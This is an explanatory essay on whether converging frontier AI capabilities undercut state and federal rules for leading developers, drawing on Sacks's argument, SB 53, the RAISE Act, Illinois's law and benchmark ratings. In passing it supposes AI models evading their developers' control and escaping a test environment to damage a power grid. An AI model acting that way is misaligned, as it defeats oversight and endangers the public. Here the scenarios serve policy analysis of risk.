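# Convergence of frontier AI capabilities as an argument against regulating a few leading developers

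## The 2025 argument and its premises

During 2025 several commentators observed that the best AI models from competing companies had become about equally capable, and concluded that no company would pull decisively ahead. The most prominent was David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Meanwhile, legislators in California, New York and Michigan were considering rules for the few companies that build the most advanced models. A long-standing worry about advanced AI is that a single company or AI system might come to dominate everyone else. If nobody can get far ahead, rules aimed at the leaders may have lost much of their purpose.

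A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability reached at a given date. Because that level rises, a model can be at the frontier one year and not the next. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering medical questions and summarizing contracts. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes frontier models as large systems that developers train on vast datasets and reuse across many applications. A frontier developer is a company or other organization that builds such models.

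People compare models mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as a few hundred programming problems with automatic checks. Developers are at capability parity on a measure when their best models have similar abilities on it. They can be at parity on one measure but not another, since two models can tie in mathematics and differ a good deal in programming. The lag between two developers is the time between one reaching a level of ability and the other reaching it.

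Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights", until the model performs well. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Sacks and many others use "open source" to mean roughly the same thing.

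### From DeepSeek to GPT-5

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't*, described it as the first model to publicly match o1, OpenAI's model for step-by-step reasoning, before Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta had done so. Rinehart (2025), in *AI's Emerging Paradox*, stressed that DeepSeek had done this at a fraction of the cost and under American controls on chip exports. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5*, later called R1 a good but ordinary model, "substantially behind the frontier", and attributed part of the excitement to a misleading cost figure of six million dollars. Whichever view is right, it had become harder to assume that a few American companies were the only ones at the frontier.

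OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after many people had spent two years expecting a major advance. Mowshowitz considered its stronger versions the best available in their classes, but acknowledged that they improved less on OpenAI's previous models than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. On August 9, Sacks published his post on X.

### What Sacks claimed

Sacks began by rejecting "Doomer narratives", which he wrote had predicted a rapid takeoff to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. A takeoff is a period in which AI systems speed up their own improvement. As he described it, the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence.

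He made three observations against this, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints them with the rest of the post. The leading models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks". Companies kept leapfrogging one another with each release, which he thought should be impossible once one of them had achieved rapid takeoff. Models were also specializing in coding, mathematics or personality, whereas in the takeoff story one model becomes all-knowing.

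Leapfrogging is good evidence that no runaway takeoff was under way among the models released by August 2025, but much weaker evidence about later years. Someone who expects a takeoff in, say, 2029 can also expect close competition until then, so people who expect a later takeoff and people who expect none could both have predicted what Sacks saw. Specialization also complicates the claim that capabilities are clustering. If one company's model is better at programming and another's at conversation, the two may tie on average while one of them leads in the skill that matters most for building the next model.

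In the rest of the post, Sacks explained why he thought this state of affairs, which he called "Goldilocks", was good. He wrote that five major American companies were competing on frontier models, and that this competition helped the United States in its race with China. (He did not name the five. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, named eight candidates.) He also wrote that open-source models offered 80 to 90 percent of the capability at 10 to 20 percent of the cost, and he wanted more American companies to make them. He expected startups to build specialized applications on the general models, and people to keep setting the goals and checking the output.

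Sacks worried most about corporate and state power combining, with a government using a dominant AI company for censorship and control. Several strong companies make that harder. The main point, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, was that competing high-performing models were diffusing power.

Sacks hedged all of this, saying that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and that the market might shrink to a few players once the investment boom ended.

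He quoted Balaji Srinivasan, a technology entrepreneur and investor, for the political conclusion. In *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, Srinivasan had argued that there is no single AGI, only many strong models "from many factions" with similar capabilities. Because no model had a large lead, Srinivasan inferred "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions" rather than one dominant AGI that destroys everybody. The phrase "human/AI fusions" reflects his view that current AI amplifies whoever uses it and has little independence.

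Healthcare Economist's *AI Quotation* (2025) quoted Srinivasan's essay on August 4, before GPT-5 came out, so his claim was not a reaction to that model's disappointing launch. He too allowed that the limits he saw in current systems might disappear.

Others have since used Sacks's religious metaphor. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026) uses "monotheism" for a future in which one AGI controls everything, and "polytheism" for a long period with many AIs of roughly equal power. Beren thinks most discussion of AI assumed the monotheistic future until recently, which supports Sacks's sense that he was contradicting a common expectation.

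The economist Tyler Cowen endorsed the post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, under the heading "David Sacks is correct". Cowen was pleased with GPT-5 but took it as evidence against the more extreme scenarios for AI, both utopian and destructive, and he found the replies to Sacks "rather unconvincing". His endorsement shows that the view had serious supporters outside the administration, but he added little argument of his own.

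### The step to regulation

Sacks did not name a bill in the August post or ask anyone to drop one. The rules at issue, which may be called frontier-firm rules, are legal duties that apply only to the few developers above a high threshold of computing power, spending or revenue. In July, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) had already argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that statutes on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted three significant state bills on the risks of frontier AI (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and one in Michigan), all focused more on transparency than on liability. California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, seven weeks after the post.

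Sacks himself connected the closeness of the leading models with regulation in a podcast interview that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published on November 3 as a16z's *David Sacks* (2025). According to the transcript in StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026), he repeated that these models were clustered and leapfrogging, then described the origins of the Biden administration's AI policy. He said advocates had persuaded the administration's staff that superintelligence was imminent and that ideally only two or three companies should have it. This vision, he said, was "fundamentally what animated the Biden executive order on AI". He argued that events were now refuting it, since DeepSeek had shown that China was not hopelessly behind and the market had turned out far more decentralized than those advocates predicted.

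That is close to an argument from parity against frontier-firm rules, though it is aimed mainly at an order that President Trump had already rescinded. Sacks gave different reasons for opposing SB 53. He called the law's transparency duties a stepping stone to a system in which Washington approves each new model, relying on an audience member's account of remarks by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. He accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would shut out smaller rivals, though he acknowledged that the company denied this. He also objected to fifty states having fifty sets of requirements. None of these objections depends on developers' capabilities converging.

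The argument below is a reconstruction. Most of its parts come from Sacks and Srinivasan, but neither of them states it in this form, and neither does Cowen.

1. The leading developers are close to one another in capability.
2. They will stay close.
3. So no developer will gain a decisive lead, meaning an advantage large enough to dominate all rivals. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term is "decisive strategic advantage".)
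4. What justifies frontier-firm rules is the danger of such a lead.

Therefore the case for frontier-firm rules is weak.

Premise 1 can be measured, and it is the only one for which Sacks offered direct evidence. Premise 2 is a forecast, and he was less sure of it than the opening of his post suggests. In the November interview he worried that the market might consolidate into a monopoly or duopoly, as internet search had, and admitted that he did not know what to do about that.

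Sacks gave one reason to doubt that a leading developer would pull away from its rivals through self-improvement. He suspected that an automated AI researcher would already have to be an AGI, because it would need to set its own goals and change direction when a project failed. If so, a company could not reach AGI by first building such a researcher and running a million copies of it, as people usually imagine. But a tool that merely made human researchers much faster could also widen a lead, and Sacks accepted that AI might do parts of the job better than people.

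The step to premise 3 depends on how large an advantage must be to be decisive. A small lead in benchmark scores might not mean a small lead in power.

Premise 4 is the furthest from anything Sacks or Srinivasan wrote. The closest passage is Sacks's account of the Biden order, which is a hostile description of other people's motives. The conclusion follows if premise 4 is worded so that the danger of a decisive lead is the only justification for frontier-firm rules. If that danger is one justification among several, parity removes only that one.

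### A second version

Another argument starts from the same closeness in capabilities but doesn't rely on decisive leads. It keeps premises 1 and 2 and replaces the other two with the claim that rules for frontier firms don't cover some developers who are just as capable. The rules would then do little for safety and might give the advantage to the developers they leave out.

This version of the argument is easier to trace in 2025. On March 13, OpenAI (2025) sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. The company wrote that DeepSeek showed America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing" (quoted in MLex, *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China*, 2025). It also asked for protection from "overly burdensome state laws", arguing that Chinese companies would benefit if American ones had to comply (Fortune, 2025). Senator Ted Cruz made a similar argument in May when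 he announced a hearing on AI, saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" (quoted in Lawfare). Sacks used the argument in November, and again in July 2026 after the release of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026).

Some of these speakers stood to gain if the argument was accepted. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* pointed out that OpenAI and Meta were citing DeepSeek to support policies they had sought before DeepSeek was well known. Their interest is a reason to check their premises carefully, but it does not make those premises false.

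An older, domestic version of this worry did not involve China. According to the Carnegie Endowment, critics of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, objected that its threshold might cover routine development but miss smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training.

The two versions depend on different gaps. The original argument requires only that the top few developers be close to one another in capability, so five equally capable American companies would satisfy it even if the rules covered all of them. The second version requires developers covered by the rules to be close to developers outside them, and in 2025 its advocates claimed less than equality between these groups. OpenAI said that America still had a lead. Sacks said that open models offered 80 to 90 percent of the capability, and in November he judged the top American companies to be ahead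 of the top Chinese ones.

The versions also differ about danger. In the original argument the main danger is remote, while in the second it may be as serious as the rules' supporters believe, and the objection is that the rules fail to reduce it. Someone can hold both and fall back on one if the other fails, but evidence for one often doesn't support the other.

### Closeness is not a stall

A third claim, that AI progress had slowed or stopped, was circulating in the same weeks. In *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, Goldman (2025) described technology leaders, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, backing away from the term AGI. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI was "effectively proven wrong" (quoted in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*). Mowshowitz reported that people in Washington were quickly deciding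 that GPT-5 had failed and that AI would not get much better.

Unlike these statements, Sacks's argument is based on the gap between developers, not on their speed. Five companies can be nearly level while all of them advance very fast. He invited the comparison by calling AGI overhyped, but he also wrote that none of it was "to gainsay the progress", and that quality, usability and price were all improving strongly across the top companies.

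Evidence that AI progress has not stalled therefore does not count against premise 1. Mowshowitz quoted the policy analyst Dean Ball's judgment that frontier models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If Ball was right, people who inferred a slowdown from GPT-5 were mistaken, but Sacks could still have been correct that the leaders were close together in capability.

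How quickly models improve matters for premise 3. A rival that trails the leader by three months is only slightly behind in ability when models improve slowly, but when they improve quickly, the leader may spend those months with abilities that the rival lacks entirely.

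## Rules aimed at a few firms, and the reasons given for them

According to premise 4, the justification for rules for frontier firms is the danger that one developer will gain a decisive lead. Legislators in California and New York wrote their reasons into the statutes, so this premise is easier to check than most claims about why a law exists.

### Whom the rules cover

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A legal trigger based on the number of operations used in training is called a compute threshold. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more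 than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, respond to the results and protect unreleased weights from theft. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model and, normally every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using such models inside the company. Every developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue, must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, but the law doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release.

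SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

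Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed those changes on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The changes replaced New York's compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final text, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them and pay a share of the cost of supervision by an office within the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates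 the state's banks and insurers. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. The law's main novelty is a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The version the state Senate passed again sets the thresholds at 10²⁶ operations and $500 million (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must see unredacted documents. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers need no framework or audit until a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm thinks the three states have in effect set a national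 standard, since the leading developers operate in all of them.

None of these laws names a company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta pass the revenue test easily, but developers seldom disclose how many operations they used to train a model, so outsiders can't always tell who meets the compute test.

Congress could still override state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In December, Smith expected the patchwork of state rules to outlast the midterm elections, though she thought a federal standard was possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

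The European Union's AI Act has no revenue test. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Under this definition, a company that catches up with the leaders comes under the rules too. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine providers followed in August 2026. The Commission can also tell a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

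### The June 2026 order and Anthropic's proposal

The US federal government took a different route when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order followed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had shown how good a model could be at finding software flaws. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. Nothing in the order may be read as creating a licensing or preclearance requirement.

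Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the 30 days as preceding general release, but the order's wording puts them before the release to partners, which may come earlier. Chatham House also reports that lobbying cut the period from 90 days. Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, seems to have influenced the order's final form. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump rejected a stronger draft hours before he was due to sign it on May 21, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns.

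The order does not create a frontier-firm rule in the sense used here, because participation is voluntary and the company's size is irrelevant. It is less clear how voluntary participation is in practice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to model* (2026) argues that the order is backed by the threat of export controls. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority for this was plausible and the facts were unclear.

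Anthropic itself asked for more formal powers that month in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), addressed mainly to the federal government. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. They would also publish a risk report at least every six months and engage an outside evaluator.

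Anthropic lists options for the power to block a release without settling on one design. An agency could act if a developer had skipped a required report, if the outside evaluator had lacked independence, qualifications, time or access, or if an assessment had found that a model still posed a significant catastrophic risk despite its safeguards. The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from deploying more covered models until it had fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To guard against overreach, lawmakers could make the agency go to court for each remedy, and could also forbid it to act on its own estimate of the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts these options with a proposal OpenAI published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator cannot block anything.

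Another safeguard Anthropic lists would require the agency to hold all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards. That provision would be of little use if one developer were far ahead of the rest. This is still only a proposal, and Anthropic would be among the companies it covered.

### Regulating companies instead of models

All three state laws use training compute as their starting point. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote that they thought this a poor basis for regulation, using California's vetoed SB 1047 as their main example. No research had shown that models become dangerous at 10²⁶ operations, and most of the bill's supporters treated the number as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan did not object to rough proxies, which are common in law, but argued that this one was already tracking capability less closely.

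Their evidence was o1, which OpenAI had improved through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and by letting it work longer on each question. A count of training operations does not include that extra working time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, yet it could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics.

It is also hard to define which computing power should count toward the threshold. For example, the total might or might not include what a developer uses to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a training run after a failure. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer using a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then training a new model that stays under the threshold. Two states might count differently, and a developer might arrange its training to stay just below the threshold.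 SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run.

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also catches more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, and a small regulator has to spread its effort over all of them. (California's Department of Technology must advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update the definitions, but it cannot change them itself.) A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would avoid these problems, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would encourage developers not to investigate what their models can do, so that they could stay outside the law.

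They therefore propose an entity-based trigger, which depends on a feature of the company rather than the model. In their sample wording, the law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. Companies' budgets change more slowly than training methods, and legislators can follow them more easily. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking, bankruptcy and labor law.

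Ball and Ramakrishnan also base much of their case for regulating whole firms on the comparison with banks. Once a medicine leaves the factory, its maker rarely does anything that makes it more dangerous, so it makes sense to regulate medicines one product at a time. A financial product can become risky overnight if the bank behind it fails in its procedures, so many rules apply to the bank as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking. A system with hundreds of millions of users needs continuous monitoring because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. A developer can also create dangers that do not come from any model's properties, for example by failing to protect a powerful algorithm from foreign spies or to screen its staff for saboteurs.

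The state laws go partway toward this approach. They test a company's revenue, but only if the company has also crossed the compute threshold. And because they measure revenue rather than spending, a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could spend billions on training and still count as small in California. The $1 billion spending test would cover it. Anthropic's proposal allows either measure.

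Ball and Ramakrishnan expected the frontier to consist of five to ten American firms. Their case for special rules therefore assumes several developers from the start, and no step in it fails if those developers turn out to be equally capable. They do bring up leads once, in their conclusion, where the size of America's lead over authoritarian rivals is one of the questions that should decide how strict the rules are. They also concede that an entity-based law may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to developers behind the frontier, a problem for which they have no good answer. (Ball later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, so one of the best-known arguments for frontier-firm rules came from a future colleague of Sacks.)

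### Which reasons need a single leader

The table sorts the main reasons for frontier-firm rules by whether they depend on one developer being far ahead.

| Reason | Where it appears | Does it need a single leader? |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents in development | State definitions of catastrophic risk, which include development and storage as well as use | No. Any developer with a capable enough model can have one. |
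| Misuse of a released model | SB 53's findings; the June 2026 order; Anthropic | No, but restraining one developer achieves less if an equally capable model is available elsewhere. |
| Loss of control | SB 53's findings; Anthropic | No, although a runaway system might be harder to stop if it had no near rivals. |
| Public information about risk | Findings of SB 53 and the RAISE Act; Ball and Ramakrishnan | No. |
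| Regulators' scarce attention | Ball and Ramakrishnan | No. It needs the number of frontier developers to be small. |
| Dominance by one developer | Sacks's account of the Biden order | Yes. |

None of the California legislature's 16 findings concerns dominance by one company. In AGORA's copy of the law, the finding about danger concerns "malicious uses and malfunctions", with hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. According to another, the law covers only a few companies in order to watch the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The legislature also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

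The findings in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) are shorter than California's and borrow much of their wording. Both legislatures observed that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information. That complaint is about differences among several companies. The closest either legislature comes to discussing market power is a remark that transparency can advance competition. Illinois included no findings, but a supporter quoted in the Daily Herald warned against letting "a handful of actors" evade accountability, again referring to a group rather than a single company.

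The expert report behind SB 53 supports the same conclusion. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a panel of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, for a better framework (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Its June 2025 report sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunction and the systemic effects of wide deployment. The systemic category is the closest to a concern about concentration, but five companies can deploy AI as widely as one can.

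Regulators' limited attention is a reason to apply rules to only a few companies, but unlike the other reasons, it is not a reason to have rules at all. Its force also depends on how many developers have similar capabilities. An agency can follow five to ten firms closely, but if a hundred were equally capable, its limited attention would no longer give it a basis for choosing which to watch.

Anthropic's fourth risk, automated research, comes closest in these documents to the takeoff Sacks had in mind. But Anthropic includes it because faster research could worsen the dangers from weapons, hacking and loss of control. The framework does not mention the advantage one company might gain over the others.

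### Five equally capable developers

Suppose five developers have equally capable models. Each has a 2 percent chance per year (an invented figure) of causing an accident that meets the states' definition of catastrophe, perhaps because a model escapes from a test environment and damages a power grid. No developer leads, so if premise 4 were right, the rules would have lost their purpose.

Suppose five developers each have a 2 percent chance of causing an accident in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident that year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 percent. If a rule halves the risk of each developer that follows it, that chance falls to about 4.9 percent when all five follow the rule, but only to about 8.7 percent when one does. Equality among the five is therefore a reason to apply the rule to all of them rather than to drop it.

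If five developers merely divide up work that a single developer would otherwise have done, each carries a fifth of the risk, and the total is about 2 percent, no lower than for one developer. The argument from parity would hold only if the total were much lower. It would not help if the five shared the same flawed method either, because their accidents would then tend to happen together, making them less frequent but potentially larger.

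Parity could do some good after an accident. If one developer's model began attacking computer networks, the other four would have equally strong tools for finding and repairing the weaknesses. Their models would probably be much less useful for containing a pathogen that someone had already released.

Misuse differs from accidents because a person who wants to do harm can choose among the models. If one of the five has weak safeguards, an attacker will use that one, and strict rules for the other four achieve little. The legislators appear to have anticipated that a developer might excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same one. Their definition of catastrophic risk doesn't allow this excuse, because it leaves out information the public can already find in similar form only if the source is something other than a general-purpose AI model. Attackers can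 still use a rival's model, however, when its developer is a foreign company or an open-weight publisher that the rules don't reach.

Parity between developers would weaken early government access, the main measure in the June order, more than anything in the state laws. Early access gives officials and chosen partners time to fix weaknesses before attackers can use the model to find them. If another company already sells an equally capable model, attackers can use that one, and 30 days with the new model are much less useful. The policy therefore depends on some company being ahead, though a lead of a few months would be enough, even without dominance.

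### If lawmakers feared one runaway system

A defender of the parity argument can reply that official findings don't reliably show why people supported a law. Legislators choose language that will survive committees and courts, and a law aimed at "catastrophic risk" is easier to defend than one aimed at a runaway superintelligence. SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a bill that many people worried about superintelligence had supported. Sacks gave a similar account of the Biden order. If supporters feared a single system improving itself beyond anyone's reach, good evidence that no such system is coming should change their minds about the law, whatever its text.

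Someone who backed SB 53 only for that reason ought to reconsider if parity looks likely to last, but there is little sign that such people decided the outcome. The California Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill by 37 votes to 0, and one fear about superintelligence is unlikely to explain a unanimous vote. New York and Illinois enacted their laws after DeepSeek's R1 and Sacks's post, when legislators could easily have heard that the leading developers were close together. The June order came from the administration in which Sacks had served, and it concerns cybersecurity. This evidence is weak, since some of the legislators may have heard the claim about parity and not believed it.

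A better version of the reply makes no guesses about motives. Suppose we score a rule's drawbacks at 6, the benefit of preventing a runaway leader at 5, and all its other benefits together at 4. The benefits total 9, so the rule is worth having. Lasting parity would remove the first benefit and leave only 4, so the rule would no longer be worth having, even though most of the reasons for it still held. Premise 4 is therefore stronger than the argument requires, because preventing dominance doesn't have to be a rule's only justification, as long as the other benefits don't outweigh the drawbacks.

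Whether the remaining reasons justify a rule depends on how burdensome it is. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarizes the three state laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They mostly require large companies to write documents that the major developers were already publishing, and even fairly weak reasons can justify that requirement. Illinois's audits are more burdensome, and a power to block releases could be far more so, since a mistaken decision might keep a useful model from millions of people. If someone supports that power mainly because they fear a runaway leader, evidence of lasting parity weakens their case more than it weakens the case for SB 53. This would apply to Anthropic's version of the power only if that fear outweighed the risks the company actually cites, which are weapons, hacking and loss of control.

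## How closely matched the leading models are

In premise 1, how "close" models are can be measured by the gap between two models' scores on the same test on the same day, the lag between developers, or turnover, meaning how often a new model takes the top place. Commentators don't always say which they mean.

The time lag between two companies, the gap in their scores and how often the lead changes do not always move together. Suppose the leader's score rises by 10 points a month and its only rival is always exactly one month behind. The lag is short, but the rival trails by 10 points and never takes the lead. If progress slows to 1 point a month while the rival remains one month behind, the gap in score falls to 1 point. The two companies then look much better matched, although the rival is no quicker at catching up than before.

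The figures below concern the general ability of released models, since outsiders can't usually test what a company keeps to itself.

### What an Arena rating means

Much of the talk about convergence comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its chance of winning a vote is

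P = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two models with the same rating each win half the time. A model rated 400 points higher than its opponent wins 91 percent of the time.

*Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, reports that Anthropic's best model had a rating of 1,503 points in March 2026 and OpenAI's had 1,481. The 22-point difference gives Anthropic's model an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−22/400)), or about 53 percent, against OpenAI's.

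| Pair | Ratings | Difference | Win rate of the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, March 2026 | 1,503 and 1,481 | 22 | 53% |
| Best US and best Chinese model, March 2026 | 1,503 and 1,464 | 39 | 56% |
| Best closed and best open-weight model, March 2026 | 1,503 and 1,454 | 49 | 57% |
| Anthropic and DeepSeek, March 2026 | 1,503 and 1,424 | 79 | 61% |
| Anthropic and Meta, March 2026 | 1,503 and 1,335 | 168 | 72% |
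| OpenAI and Google, early 2023 | 1,322 and 1,117 | 205 | 76% |

Someone who compared the best American model with the best Chinese one on 100 questions would have preferred the Chinese answer about 44 times.

The AI Index gives the American lead as 2.7 percent, the figure people usually quote. This is the 39-point gap divided by the Chinese model's rating of 1,464, and it means very little because Elo ratings have no natural zero. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so Arena could subtract 1,400 from every rating without changing any prediction. The two models would then have 103 and 64 points, and the American lead would be 61 percent. If Arena instead added 10,000 to every rating, the lead would be 0.3 percent. The American model would still win 56 percent of the votes in either case. The choice of which rating to divide by is also arbitrary, which is probably why the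 AI Index gives the lead of closed models over open ones as 3.3 percent in one place and 3.4 percent in another.

Another misreported figure comes from the United Nations University, which wrote that six companies were all within 25 points of each other. Stanford HAI's AI Index said this of only four companies, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, whose best models span 22 points. The next sentence of the AI Index lists all six companies in the "top tier", which may explain the mistake, but including Alibaba and DeepSeek widens the range to 79 points.

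The American lead in March 2026, a win rate of 56 percent, could mean that the models are nearly equal on everything or that the better model has a large advantage on hard questions. Suppose four in five questions are easy enough that both models answer equally well and voters choose at random, while the better model wins 80 percent of the time on the rest. Its overall win rate is then 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 = 56 percent. A rating based on everyone's questions can't separate the two cases, and the hard questions matter most for the risks that frontier-firm rules address.

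Arena's ratings have other weaknesses. According to Stanford HAI's summary, Singh and colleagues (2025) argued that developers gain an advantage if they can privately test or swap variants of a model. They also found that extra Arena-style data improves a model's results on tests derived from Arena, so a high rating may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

With those reservations, the ratings show that the leading companies converged, and roughly when. OpenAI was far ahead in early 2023. A year before the March 2026 ratings, the best models of the top four companies were still spread over about 97 points, which means the first would be expected to beat the fourth 64 percent of the time. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) reports that the difference between the top two models fell from 4.9 percent in 2023 to 0.7 percent in 2024. These percentages have the same defect as the earlier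 ones, but 0.7 percent of a rating near 1,400 is about 10 points, so the top two were almost even by then.

The 2025 edition also reported that Chinese models had nearly caught up on ordinary benchmarks. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the American lead fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 31.6 to 3.7 on HumanEval, a programming test. But the same chapter describes both benchmarks as saturated, meaning the best models score too high for the tests to tell them apart. On MMMU, a harder test involving images, the gap was still 8.1 points.

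### August 2025 on Epoch's index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes a broader measure called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses a statistical model to combine results from more than 50 benchmarks, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which led the field when Anthropic released it in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5 scores 150. The best available score therefore rose by 20 points in under fourteen months, or about 1.5 points a month, and this rate can be used to convert a gap in points into a rough number of months.

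The table shows the models available when Sacks published his post, with the scores Epoch had calculated by June 2026.

| Model | Developer | Weights | ECI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Closed | 150.0 | 147.3–156.3 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Closed | 147.1 | 144.7–153.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Closed | 146.2 | 143.4–152.0 |
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | Alibaba | Open | 145.0 | 141.9–151.9 |
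| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | Closed | 144.3 | 141.7–150.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Open | 140.6 | 135.5–146.6 |

These scores fit Sacks's remark about clustering fairly well. Four American companies were within 5.7 points of one another, or about four months of progress, and GPT-5 was about two months ahead of its nearest rival. Only gpt-oss-120b has an interval that doesn't overlap with GPT-5's.

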